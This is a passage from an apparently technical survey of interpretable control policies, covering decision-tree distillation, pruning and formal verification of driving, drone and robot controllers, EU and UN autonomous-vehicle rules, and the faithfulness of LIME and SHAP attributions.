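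Reading the table exposed a mistake. At high vehicle speed, with the pedal pressed lightly and the engine turning fast, the table selects fifth gear, although the neighbouring entries for lower engine speeds select eighth. An engineer can see that this looks wrong, change the entry and test the table again, which nobody could do with a single parameter of the network.

Trees about nine levels deep consistently came close to the networks' fuel economy. A tree of that depth can have 511 tests. If their thresholds were all different and spread evenly over the three inputs, the table would have about five million entries, so the format is readable only for small trees.

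### What the score leaves out

Two policies with the same score can behave very differently. Al-Tamari and Kadour distilled a network that balances a pole on a cart into a tree at most seven tests deep. They added a feature called pole urgency, which combines the pole's angle with how fast the angle is changing, so that one test could represent a diagonal boundary. They also disturbed the network's actions while recording, so the data included recoveries from near-falls.

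The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs, matching the network's perfect score. But the network held the pole almost still with small, smooth corrections, while the tree kept switching the direction of the force, so the pole swung back and forth. On a real machine, such rapid switching causes wear. The tree switches this way because it can choose only from a fixed set of forces. Formulas in the leaves, like those of Paleja and colleagues, should reduce the problem.

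The size of the pole's swing is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. It reports a swing of about 0.5 radians on either side, but also says that the pole stayed within its failure limit of 0.209 radians.

The gear-shift policies had a similar weakness. The network and the tree both changed gear much more often than the existing controller, because the training reward included fuel and speed but not comfort or wear. This time the tree's fault came from the network.

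### Cutting a large tree down

Developers can start with a large tree and prune it instead of growing a small one. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) presents an algorithm that runs the tree on its task and counts how often it reaches each node. The algorithm removes a batch of the least-used nodes and runs the task again. If the score falls too far, it restores the batch and tries removing each half separately. The developer sets the largest drop in score allowed at each step and a minimum overall score, and a record of every accepted cut shows what was lost.

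Ringer and Tokic applied this to Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The network scored 262 and the initial tree, with 1,024 leaves, scored 236.5. Pruning the tree to 126 leaves reduced its score to 163.5, but at 32 leaves the score rose to 206.4, or 78% of the network's. They suggest that pruning sometimes helps by removing branches that fit chance patterns in the training data. The scores also varied widely between runs, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

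The repeated test runs are essential because a node can be rarely used but vital. They protect such a node only if the situation it handles comes up during a run. If a car met no pedestrians on the motorway during its test drives, the algorithm could remove the branch that brakes for them without changing the score.

*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) uses a complete mathematical model of the task instead of relying on test runs. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and the tool looks for a small tree whose expected result is within ε of the best possible. It drops states that the policy never reaches and states where the choice of action hardly matters. A program called a model checker calculates the tree's exact performance before the tool accepts it.

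In their example, a robot crosses a hillside to reach a repair site, with a 10% chance of sliding downhill at every step. An exact tree for the best policy has 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant states reduces it to 21 with no loss. If a drop of 0.001 in the robot's chance of success is acceptable, five nodes are enough. The robot then goes up to the top edge, right to the border, and down.

With a tolerance of ε = 0.01, the tool found trees of at most 15 nodes for 30 of 38 benchmark problems. For 18 of them, a single node was enough, so one fixed action, or a random one where that action wasn't available, was almost as good as the best policy. This is strong evidence that control problems can have simple, near-optimal policies. However, the problems come from model checking and include communication protocols, not vehicles. Also, if the tolerance applied to the chance of a crash on each trip,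 0.01 would allow one extra crash in every hundred trips.

### Regions instead of branches

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) uses linear formulas instead of a tree, each attached to a reference point among the possible states. In any state, the policy computes its action with the formula of the nearest point. The algorithm starts with one point and adds more where the network's estimates predict a poor result from the current formula.

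On Lunar Lander, about 56 regions scored 154.8 on average, compared with 161.8 for the network. Placing the new points at random gave a slightly higher score but took 152 regions. BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot with 24 inputs, was much harder. About 117 regions scored 226, while the network scored 313.

The formulas can be informative. In a simple task where a car must get out of a valley, one region's formula is full force to the right, which makes sense near the top of the final slope. The borders between regions are harder to interpret, as Deproost and colleagues acknowledge. The condition "closer to this point than to 55 others, measured over eight inputs" is exact, but a person learns much less from it than from "gap under 20 metres".

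### Size against performance

The table compares each readable model with the best network in the same study, or with the best possible policy where the study has no network. A binary tree with n leaves has 2n − 1 nodes.

| Study | Task | Size | Readable model | Network or optimum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Pong | 385 leaves (769 nodes) | 21.0 | 21.0 | none |
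| Bastani and colleagues | Half-cheetah | 4,879 leaves (9,757 nodes) | 4,014 | 4,189 | −4% |
| Vos and Verwer | Frozen Lake, largest grid | up to 8 leaves | 0.68 | 1.00 | −32% |
| Vos and Verwer | Traffic lights | up to 8 leaves | 1.00 | 1.00 | almost none |
| Paleja and colleagues | Lane keeping | 16 leaves, two-input formulas | 458.5 | 478.2 | −4% |
| Paleja and colleagues | Multi-lane ring | 16 leaves, three-input formulas | 1,280.8 | 1,239.5 | +3% |
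| Paleja and colleagues | Lunar Lander | 8 leaves, three-input formulas | 275.8 | 298.5 | −8% |
| Laflamme and colleagues | Gear shifting | 8 leaves (30 table entries) | 40.88 mpg | 46.50 mpg | −12% |
| Al-Tamari and Kadour | Pole balancing | up to 7 tests deep | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| Ringer and Tokic | Lunar Lander, pruned | 32 leaves | 206.4 | 262 | −22% |
| Ringer and Tokic | Half-cheetah | up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 | −44% |
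| Ringer and Tokic | Walker2d | up to 1,024 leaves | 1,815 | 3,917 | −54% |
| Kinská and colleagues | Robot on a hillside | 3 leaves (5 nodes) | within 0.001 of optimum | optimum | at most 0.001 |
| Deproost and colleagues | Lunar Lander | about 56 regions | 154.8 | 161.8 | −4% |
| Deproost and colleagues | BipedalWalker | about 117 regions | 226 | 313 | −28% |

The percentage a tree loses depends on how good the network was. On half-cheetah, Ringer and Tokic's tree lost 44% and the VIPER tree only 4%, yet Ringer and Tokic's tree had the higher score. Their network was much better than the one VIPER copied, although differences between simulator versions may also contribute. Kohler and colleagues report that their trees matched the network on half-cheetah. Ringer and Tokic used the same distillation method and suspect that their limit of 1,024 leaves was too low, but that explanation is hard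 to reconcile with Kohler and colleagues' result.

Formulas in the leaves seem to be worth their extra complexity. In Paleja and colleagues' experiments on Lunar Lander, a tree with eight leaves and three-input formulas scored 276 and contained 133 numbers, while a tree with 32 fixed leaves scored 192 and contained 157. However, a reader has to do some arithmetic with the formulas to find out what the spacecraft will do.

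Researchers have not agreed on how large a readable tree can be. Vos and Verwer allow eight leaves, and Kinská and colleagues set an equivalent limit of 15 nodes. Milani and colleagues allow a depth of six, which means up to 64 leaves. The Pong tree has 385 leaves, and the VIPER tree for half-cheetah has nearly 5,000. At a minute per leaf, reading the half-cheetah tree once would take about 81 hours, and the reader would still have to work out how the leaves act together as the robot moves.

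A computer can still run and check such a tree. But the tree is not simulatable in practice, because nobody could use it to predict by hand even a few seconds of the robot's behavior.

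## What can be proved about a tree policy, and do regulators ask for it?

A computer can check a decision tree against a written requirement on every possible input, even if the tree is too large for a person to read. The check produces either a proof that the tree meets the requirement or an example where it fails. But the proof covers only the tree, so it gives little assurance about the vehicle if the tree only imitates the neural network that drives it. The EU and UN rules for driverless vehicles rely mainly on documentation, recorded data and tests of behaviour.

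### How a computer checks a tree

Each leaf of a tree has a list of conditions on the input, such as "gap under 20 metres and closing speed above 5 metres per second". To check a requirement, a program takes each leaf whose action would violate it and searches for an input that meets both the leaf's conditions and the conditions under which the requirement applies. Any such input is a counterexample. If none exists, the requirement holds for every input.

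Suppose the car must brake whenever a pedestrian is in its path. The earlier four-leaf braking tree, which tests for a pedestrian first, has two leaves that don't brake. Inputs reach those leaves only when the path is clear, so the tree meets the requirement. The one-test tree "brake if the gap is short" fails because its non-braking leaf requires only a long gap. A counterexample is a pedestrian in the path with a long gap to the vehicle ahead.

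For larger trees, engineers can pass the logical and arithmetic conditions to a solver such as Z3, which either finds values that satisfy them or proves that none exist. A tree has only as many cases to check as it has leaves. Neural networks are harder to check this way because, in a common type of network, each unit is either active or inactive, so the number of possible combinations doubles with every added unit.

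### What VIPER's trees could prove

Among other properties, Bastani and colleagues checked the robustness of the trees that VIPER copied from neural networks, meaning how far the inputs can change before the tree's action changes. For every leaf with a different action, they calculated the smallest change that would reach it, measuring the size of a change by the input that changes most.

For example, a tree might brake only if the gap is under 20 metres and the closing speed is above 5 metres per second. With a gap of 26 metres and a closing speed of 3 metres per second, it does not brake. To reach the braking leaf, the gap has to shrink by 6 and the speed has to rise by 2, so the distance is 6, the larger of the two changes. Measurement errors smaller than that can't change the decision.

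For the 769-node Pong tree, this calculation took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five randomly chosen states. The researchers also ran Reluplex, a leading neural network verifier at the time, on a network that plays Pong. It finished four of the states in 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds but had not finished the fifth after an hour. The tree's results were also more precise, to within 0.00001, compared with 0.1 for the network. Larger trees take longer to check, and one with 7,967 nodes took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

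Robustness doesn't mean that the action is right. A policy that never moved the paddle would be perfectly robust and would lose.

To prove that a policy never loses, the researchers needed equations for how the ball and paddle move. They did not have these for the Atari version of Pong, so they wrote a simplified game in which a paddle guards the bottom of the screen and the ball bounces off the other three sides. VIPER's tree for this game had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests.

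The requirement was that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same is true after every return, so the paddle never misses. Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it.

Bastani and colleagues fixed this in two ways. One was to add a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where the tree had failed. The other was to make the paddle one unit longer. With either change, Z3 proved that the tree never loses, and each check took less than five seconds.

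The original network did not have this fault, so copying introduced it. The researchers could not tell whether the network had other faults.

### Near-perfect scores and rare failures

Many proofs cover only a limited number of steps. Using a linear approximation of the motion, Bastani and colleagues proved that a three-node tree keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart for the first ten steps. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) checked six policies for the same task over 200 steps. Three were VIPER trees and three came from a method that trains trees directly. All six had near-perfect scores and passed for the first ten steps, but none passed for all 200. For one, the proof reached only step 27.

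Their method works as follows:

1. Start with a box that contains every possible starting state.
2. Cut the box along the tree's thresholds, so that the tree takes a single action throughout each piece.
3. Move each piece forward by one time step and enclose the result in a new box.
4. Repeat, checking whether any box extends into unsafe states.

Because the new boxes can be slightly too large, an "unsafe" result may be a false alarm, but a "safe" result is still a proof. For two of the VIPER trees, though, König and colleagues found real starting states from which the policy fails before step 200. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a failure.

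VESPA also uses the counterexamples to improve the tree. It traces each possible failure back to earlier states, then retrains the tree with about half of the practice runs starting from those states. In 48 runs on the pole task, the average number of proven steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with at least 85.2 for the same procedure without counterexamples. No tree passed for all 200 steps, mostly because the computer ran out of memory. The average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

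The results were better on the task where a car must get out of a valley. None of the 12 original trees passed, but 53 of 60 VESPA runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. Without counterexamples, 46 of 60 runs produced this proof.

Both tasks have few variables and known equations of motion. A car in traffic has many more variables, and nobody has exact equations for what other drivers will do.

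Neural network verifiers have improved since 2018, so the timings for Reluplex are a poor guide to current tools. König and colleagues cite earlier proofs on the valley task for a neural network (2022) and for trees (2023), and both covered only 15% to 30% of the starting positions. They also list three methods, published between 2022 and 2024, that use a verifier's counterexamples to repair neural network policies. Trees still have a practical advantage because their thresholds divide the inputs into simple boxes, but proofs about neural network policies are now possible on small tasks.

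### Checking predictions about other drivers

Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues (2021), in *GRIT*, verified trees for part of a self-driving car's prediction step. The trees estimate where another vehicle is heading, such as which exit it will take at a junction. They use named quantities, including the vehicle's speed, its angle in the lane and whether it is in the correct lane for a given exit. The researchers trained 47 trees, with at most seven tests on any path, on recorded traffic at three junctions and a roundabout.

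A neural network trained for comparison was the most accurate method overall. The trees did about as well at two of the four locations and slightly worse at the other two.

At one junction, Brewitt and colleagues proved that the trees always give "turn left" as the most likely goal for a vehicle in the left-turn lane. The equivalent requirement for the straight-on lane failed. In the counterexample, a vehicle in that lane has stopped 78 metres from its goal, angled slightly to the left, and the trees give it an 80% chance of turning left. They did prove a weaker requirement, that a vehicle in the straight-on lane always gets at least a 20% chance of going straight on. Checking a requirement took an average of 65.2 milliseconds per tree.

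Two broader requirements covered all the locations. The first was that being in the correct lane for a goal should never make that goal less likely, other things being equal. This held for 43 of the 47 trees. The second applied to a vehicle that has stopped with no stopped vehicle in front of it. If the stopped vehicle would have to cross an oncoming vehicle's lane to reach a goal, the oncoming vehicle should not make that goal less likely. This held for 44 trees.

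Brewitt and colleagues looked at the counterexamples to the lane requirement and judged the predictions reasonable because, for instance, a slow vehicle in the wrong lane may still be about to turn. The solver can show that a tree breaks a requirement, but people have to decide whether to change the tree or the requirement.

These proofs apply to the system that makes the predictions, because the trees don't imitate anything. They still assume that perception supplies correct inputs.

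### The drone study: a proof about an imitation

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) tried to verify a team of simulated drones controlled by neural networks. In the main experiment, five drones have 200 steps to capture three fixed targets on a 20-by-20 grid. At each step, a drone moves one cell or stays put, and sends one of 128 possible messages to drones within range. In the original training tests, the network-controlled drones captured all three targets in about 74% of episodes.

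The researchers distilled each drone's network into a tree using 100,000 recorded decisions. Each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes and about as many leaves. The trees had an output fidelity of 97.9% on 20,000 other decisions.

Output fidelity depended heavily on the choice of inputs. It was 78.2% with the 14 raw numbers that each drone observes. Adding spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised it to 89.4%. Features describing the messages raised it to 94.7%, and features describing task progress raised it to 97.9%.

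Farooq and Iqbal then translated the trees into a probabilistic model and gave it to PRISM, a program that calculates how likely different events are. Modelling all five drones together would have involved too many states, so they calculated the collision probability for each of the ten pairs and added these up. The sum can overstate the overall probability of a collision but not understate it, if the figures for the pairs are correct. The whole check took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

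The trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The drones did not capture all the targets often enough or specialise in different roles as much as required. The researchers also ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes for comparison.

| Requirement | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Collision in at most 1% of episodes | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the area in at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
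| Safe separation throughout in at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured in at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured in at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture in at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The safety figures are close, but this is an observation from simulation. To get a guarantee for the networks, Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case bound:

network's collision probability ≤ tree's collision probability + H × ε

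Here H is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the share of decisions on which tree and network disagree. The bound assumes that any single disagreement could cause a collision. With their numbers it gives

0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

A probability can't be more than 1, so this rules nothing out, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge.

The bound guarantees a collision probability of at most 1% only if ε is at most (0.01 − 0.003)/200 = 0.000035, which is an output fidelity of 99.9965%. Even one disagreement in the 20,000 validation decisions would exceed this limit. Deeper trees, with about 4,200 internal nodes each, reached only 98.3% fidelity.

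Farooq and Iqbal point out that only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells, which may explain why the safety figures match so closely. But even if no other disagreement could cause a collision, the same formula would give about 30% (0.003 + 200 × 0.021 × 0.07).

The calculation for the trees is also approximate. PRISM needs a model of how the other drones behave around each pair, and the researchers estimated this from 1,000 simulated episodes. For seven drones, they allow an error of up to 0.08 percentage points for each of the 21 pairs, or 1.68 points in total. They write that this leaves the collision probability well below the 1% limit, but the total error allowance alone exceeds it.

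They state clearly that they verify an abstraction, not the networks. The evidence about the networks comes from the simulated episodes, which they could have run without any trees. A proof about an imitating tree is not a proof about the network, because the network can fail in a state where the tree doesn't. The reverse can also happen, as with VIPER's toy Pong tree, which had a fault that its network did not share.

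The trees would be more useful if they flew the drones, because PRISM's results would then apply to the actual controllers, although they would still depend on the model of the other drones. The drones would perform somewhat worse, capturing all the targets in about 44% of episodes instead of 48%.

It is also possible to verify the network without a tree. Farooq and Iqbal mention COOL-MC, a 2022 tool that runs the network on each state and builds the probabilistic model from the resulting actions. This avoids the errors a tree makes when imitating the network, but COOL-MC handles only a single agent.

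Trees of this size are also no longer readable. For human review, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting parts with 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves. An engineer can read such a part, but the proof depends on the whole tree.

### What an attribution can add to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some of its claims cover every situation of a certain kind, such as "the car never accelerates towards a pedestrian in its path". Examples of safe behaviour can't prove such a claim, however many there are, because a single counterexample would disprove it.

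LIME and SHAP explain one output at a time, so they can't prove claims of this kind. Even 10,000 correct attributions would cover only 10,000 inputs. A SHAP value of zero also doesn't prove that a planner ignores a feature, as the earlier braking planners showed.

Attributions are more useful for finding faults. If SHAP attributes the braking mostly to the crossing stripes, an engineer knows to test the car with stripes but no pedestrians, and with pedestrians but no stripes. Those test results belong in the safety case because they show what the car does. Engineers could also compare attributions before and after a software update to decide which situations to retest.

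A proof about a tree policy supports a stronger claim, but the manufacturer still has to show that perception supplies the right inputs, that the equations in the proof describe the real vehicle, and that the requirement is the right one.

### What EU law asks of manufacturers

Atakishiyev and colleagues write that autonomous vehicles need to explain how they reach their decisions to comply with regulations in many jurisdictions. The EU rules for driverless vehicles instead require manufacturers to explain the system to an approval authority before it goes on the market.

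The main text is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It imposes three groups of duties.

Manufacturers must explain the functions of an automated driving system (ADS), its control strategies and the measures that keep it safe. They must also list all input variables and describe "how each variable affects the ADS behaviour". The authority spot-checks whether the safety argument is understandable, logical and implemented.

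This requires the manufacturer to explain how the system behaves in general, not individual braking decisions. With a small tree with named inputs, the manufacturer could answer the question about variables exactly. For a network with camera input, it would presumably describe whole sensors or types of object instead of pixels. The documentation requirements do not prescribe a readable model, a formal proof or a method such as SHAP.

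The system must record 17 types of event, including the start of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision and a failure. Ordinary braking is not on the list. For each event, the system stores the time, the position, the software version and, "as appropriate", the reason. The reason could help an accident investigator, but a short entry such as "obstacle detected" would not show why the network classified something as an obstacle.

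**Testing behaviour.** The authority tests the vehicle on a track and in real traffic, and simulates faults in individual components. For example, on urban and rural roads, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a visible pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. The results must also match the manufacturer's description of the system, which can help catch a plausible but wrong description, at least in the situations tested.

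Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, similarly concludes that the regulation as a whole evaluates the system's overall behaviour in chosen scenarios rather than the mechanisms of specific components. Eriksson argues that approval never resolves the uncertainty about how these vehicles will behave, and that much of the assessment continues after they are on the road.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. It added requirements for automated valet parking, changed several definitions and revised the rules on suppliers. The duties to explain the system and record data stayed the same.

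### The UN rules, the AI Act and aviation

A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). An AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as their effective date.

Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) lists manufacturers' main duties. They must have audited safety processes, carry out credible tests and provide structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor and report on vehicles in service and equip them with a data storage system. None of these duties in itself requires manufacturers to explain individual decisions.

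There are two parallel texts, a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation No. 185. *ADS* (2026), on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes the Global Technical Regulation as requiring a safety case and simulated, track and real-world tests. According to a session report on the same site, the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers could therefore include a proof about a tree, or tests chosen on the basis of an attribution, as evidence.

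The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has broader transparency requirements, but most of them don't apply directly to vehicles. Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output, but this doesn't apply directly to products covered by EU vehicle and aviation safety law (Article 2(2)). Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. A later version of Regulation 2022/1426 could therefore require the output of AI systems in driverless cars to be interpretable.

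In aviation, the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closer to asking for explanations of the model itself. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning separates explanations for operators, who need them in time to act, from explanations for developers, certifiers and accident investigators. EASA also asks applicants to record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. But the paper is guidance, not law, and it covers only AI that assists people or works alongside them, so it doesn't yet apply to a drone that makes its own decisions without a person involved.

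## What have LIME and SHAP shown on vehicles, drones and robots?

Researchers have applied LIME, SHAP and similar attribution methods to neural networks that process car camera images, a robot that steers using lidar and a ship that docks itself. These studies mostly show that the explanations look plausible to people. Few test whether the explanations are faithful to the network. People sometimes prefer the less faithful explanations.

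### Faithful or persuasive?

*A Novel Hybrid XAI Solution for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) combines LIME and SHAP to explain three image networks on KITTI, a collection of driving recordings. It reports a fidelity above 85%, an "interpretability factor" above 80% and a consistency above 70%, all higher than the scores of older explanation methods.

It is hard to draw conclusions about driving from these percentages. ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and SegNet are types of network that recognise what is in an image, so explaining their output wouldn't show why a planner braked. Like any fidelity figure, the 85% also depends on which inputs the researchers tested. Inference took 0.28 seconds for ResNet-18, 0.571 for ResNet-50 and 3.889 for SegNet. The researchers consider these times suitable for use on board, but a car at 50 km/h travels 54 metres in the 3.889 seconds SegNet takes.

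Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the faithfulness and persuasiveness of explanations separately. They trained three networks on 500 pairs of consecutive road images to judge whether the car could accelerate, steer left or steer right, then compared four attribution methods. Grad-CAM, saliency and integrated gradients use the network's gradients to score individual pixels or small regions. The fourth method covers up one object at a time, such as a vehicle or traffic light, and records how much the output changes.

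To test faithfulness, the researchers covered the parts of the image that an explanation ranked highest and checked whether the network's output changed. It should change a lot if those parts mattered. They compared methods only when the covered areas were equal. For example, if the top three objects filled 23% of an image, they also covered the top 23% of pixels. To test persuasiveness, they asked five licensed drivers to rate the heat maps from 1 to 5.

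| Network | Output similarity after covering: objects | Best pixel method | Drivers' rating: objects | Best pixel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN-18 | 30.9 | 32.0 | 4.20 | 3.43 |
| LRCN-50 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 3.52 | 2.99 |
| 3D-CNN | 33.4 | 38.6 | 3.82 | 3.24 |

A lower similarity means a more faithful explanation, so the object method did better on both measures for all three networks. But the faithfulness test favours this method because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the method ranks objects by what happens when it covers them, and the test then covers the top-ranked ones. Object size could also explain part of both results, because covering a large object removes more of the image, and large objects tend to be close to the car, so drivers expect them to matter.

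On LRCN-18, saliency was the least faithful of the four methods, but drivers rated it highest of the three pixel methods. On LRCN-50, integrated gradients was the most faithful pixel method but got the lowest rating. The ratings are rough because there were only five participants, but a developer who relied on them would not have chosen the most faithful pixel method for either network.

The comparison leaves out LIME and SHAP. Zhang and colleagues write that LIME can't explain these networks because it hides patches of pixels, which are harder to follow from one image to the next than objects are. This objection applies to LIME's usual patches, but LIME works with any parts a person can recognise, including objects. Covering one object at a time is close to using LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood, where only single changes count.

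### Driving commentary from a tree and TreeSHAP

A decision tree's path gives specific conditions, some of which may be irrelevant, while SHAP ranks features without stating conditions. Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues combined the two in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (2022) to produce sentences about driving.

They began by recording a driving instructor who spoke his thoughts aloud while driving in London. He usually said what he saw, then what he planned to do, and added general remarks after the manoeuvre. He mentioned only the most relevant observations, and he often said what would have happened if he had acted differently.

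The researchers labelled video frames from these drives and trained a random forest on a sample of 2,755 to predict whether the car would stop, move, or change lane to the left or right. The forest had five inputs: the most important road user in each of three lanes, the traffic light and the car's next planned action. It was right on 75% of the test frames. To explain a prediction, the program works as follows:

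1. It finds the trees in the forest that voted for the predicted action and picks the one whose features are most typical of them.
2. It reads the path through that tree and merges repeated conditions on the same feature.
3. It calculates SHAP values with TreeSHAP and keeps the condition with the highest value, plus any others at least half as high.
4. It turns the remaining conditions into a sentence.

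In one scene, the car stops behind a stationary vehicle at a red light, but the explanation mentions only the light. For a "what if" explanation, the program finds a nearby leaf with a different action and reverses the condition that separates the two leaves.

Filtering a path by SHAP value can remove a necessary condition. Under the earlier braking policy, the car brakes for a pedestrian or for a short gap that it is closing fast. Suppose the background data come from a test track where 10% of moments have a pedestrian in the path, 10% have a short gap and 90% have a high closing speed, and these conditions are independent. The car brakes with no pedestrian in the path because the gap is short and closing fast. The short gap gets a SHAP value of +0.81 and the closing speed only +0.05, because a high closing speed is normal on this track. The filter would keep "the gap is short, so the car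 brakes", which is false as a general rule because the car doesn't brake for a short gap that is steady. The algorithm that Izza and colleagues use to shorten paths avoids this error by checking that the remaining conditions still guarantee the output.

To test how plausible their explanations were, Omeiza and colleagues measured how similar the sentences were to reference explanations based on their own labels. They also asked 20 people with UK driving licences to rate explanations for 12 short videos. On average, 14 of the 20 judged the explanation for a stop fully correct, but only two or three did so for a lane change to the right. The forest had fewer examples of lane changes to learn from.

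The forest models the behaviour of a human driver, so these ratings don't measure faithfulness to a self-driving system. People also did much of the explaining before the forest was trained, by choosing which road user mattered most in each lane. The test frames were a random sample, so some may have come from the same scenes as the training frames, in which case accuracy on new roads may be lower than 75%.

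### Sensor readings that cannot occur together

LIME and SHAP both test a network on altered inputs. A robot's sensors all measure the same surroundings, so many of these inputs would combine readings that could not physically occur together.

In *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) applied SHAP to a network that uses lidar distance measurements to steer a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot. They coloured each laser point on the robot's display by its SHAP value, so a developer can see which parts of the surroundings influenced the steering without having to interpret a list of numbers.

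But neighbouring laser points usually hit the same surface, so the first layer of this network processes them together. If SHAP takes one point from the current scan and the next from a scan at another moment, it can create a gap in a solid wall or an obstacle one laser beam wide. The training data may not have included any scans like this, so the network's response is a poor guide to how it normally steers.

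A drone with two altimeters, a barometer and a laser, shows what this does to the numbers. Suppose both read "low" in half of the background data and both read "high" in the other half. Network A climbs if the barometer reads "low" and ignores the laser. Network B climbs only if both read "low". The two networks act identically at every recorded moment. When the drone is low and climbs, the SHAP values are:

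| Calculation | Barometer | Laser |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, network A | +0.5 | 0 |
| Interventional, network B | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Conditional, either network | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The interventional treatment distinguishes the networks only because it tests cases where the altimeters disagree. The difference between the networks matters to an engineer who wants to know what happens if the barometer fails, but not to an investigator studying a flight on which both sensors worked. The conditional treatment, which uses only recorded combinations, assigns credit to the laser even in network A.

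Some combinations of input values could not occur even with a faulty sensor. In *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) describe a pendulum whose controller receives the horizontal and vertical position of the free end, which always moves on a circle. If the end of a one-metre pendulum is at (0.6, 0.8), changing the second number to 0 describes a pendulum only 0.6 metres long. They suggest using the angle as the input instead, or requiring the altered states to stay on the circle. The first solution is simpler, but it requires a short list of independent quantities that fully describe the machine, and a camera image or lidar scan has no such list.

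### A tree beside the network on a docking ship

Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) tried a different way of getting attributions in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*. They trained a tree to imitate a neural network that docks a simulated ship. The network receives nine inputs, including the berth's position, the ship's velocity and the distance to the nearest obstacle. It sets the force of three thrusters and the angle of two of them.

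Each leaf of the tree contains a linear formula for every output. While the network steers, the tree receives the same inputs, and the formulas in the active leaf supply the attributions. The share of feature f is

I_f = w_f x_f / Σ |w_j x_j|

where x_f is the feature's value and w_f is its coefficient in the formula. The tree takes time to build, but after that each explanation needs only a few tests and multiplications. The researchers chose this approach because they considered SHAP too costly for real-time use and wanted to understand the whole policy as well as single outputs.

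The first tree had 681 leaves, and its outputs differed from the network's by an average of about 8% to 9% of their range. When the tree steered the ship, it failed about 3% more often than the network. In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) improved the method by making the tree test the ship's position first, then obstacles, then velocity.

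| Tree | Leaves | Average error, as a share of each output's range |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 467 | 4% to 8% |
| Ordered tests | 100 | 2% to 3% |
| Ordered tests | 312 | 1% to 2% |

The ordered trees were smaller and more accurate, but Gjærum and colleagues still consider them too large for a person to simulate. The network also remained better at docking than the trees. The researchers point out that if a tree could match the network, it could replace it, and the tree's attributions would then be certain to describe the system in control.

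These errors measure output fidelity and don't show whether the attributions are right. The formula for I_f gives a reason to doubt them. Once the ship has reached the berth, the tree gives most of the credit to the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. The researchers consider this correct because those inputs keep changing there while the distances to the berth stay almost constant. But the formula multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value, and the distances to the berth are then close to zero, so they would get little credit however strongly the network responded to them.

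SHAP would give a different attribution in the same situation. For a linear formula with independent inputs, a feature's SHAP value is w_f × (x_f − average x_f). Suppose a thruster's force rises by 0.1 kilonewtons for each metre to the berth, and the average distance in the background data is 200 metres. At the berth, the distance contributes nothing in the tree's formula, but its SHAP value is −20 kilonewtons, because the force is 20 kilonewtons lower than it would be at the average distance. Both calculations describe the formula correctly, so a study that compared the tree's attributions with SHAP's would find disagreement even if the tree copied the network perfectly. The docking studies compare the trees only with the network's outputs, so they don't settle which method explains the network better.

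The tree's attributions have other limitations. They leave out the tests on the way to the leaf, although these helped determine the output. They can change abruptly when the ship crosses from one leaf's region into another's. If a leaf's formula is a constant, it provides no attributions. Correlated inputs are a problem here too. Near the quay, the distances to the berth and to the nearest obstacle often shrink together, so very different coefficients can fit the network's outputs equally well.

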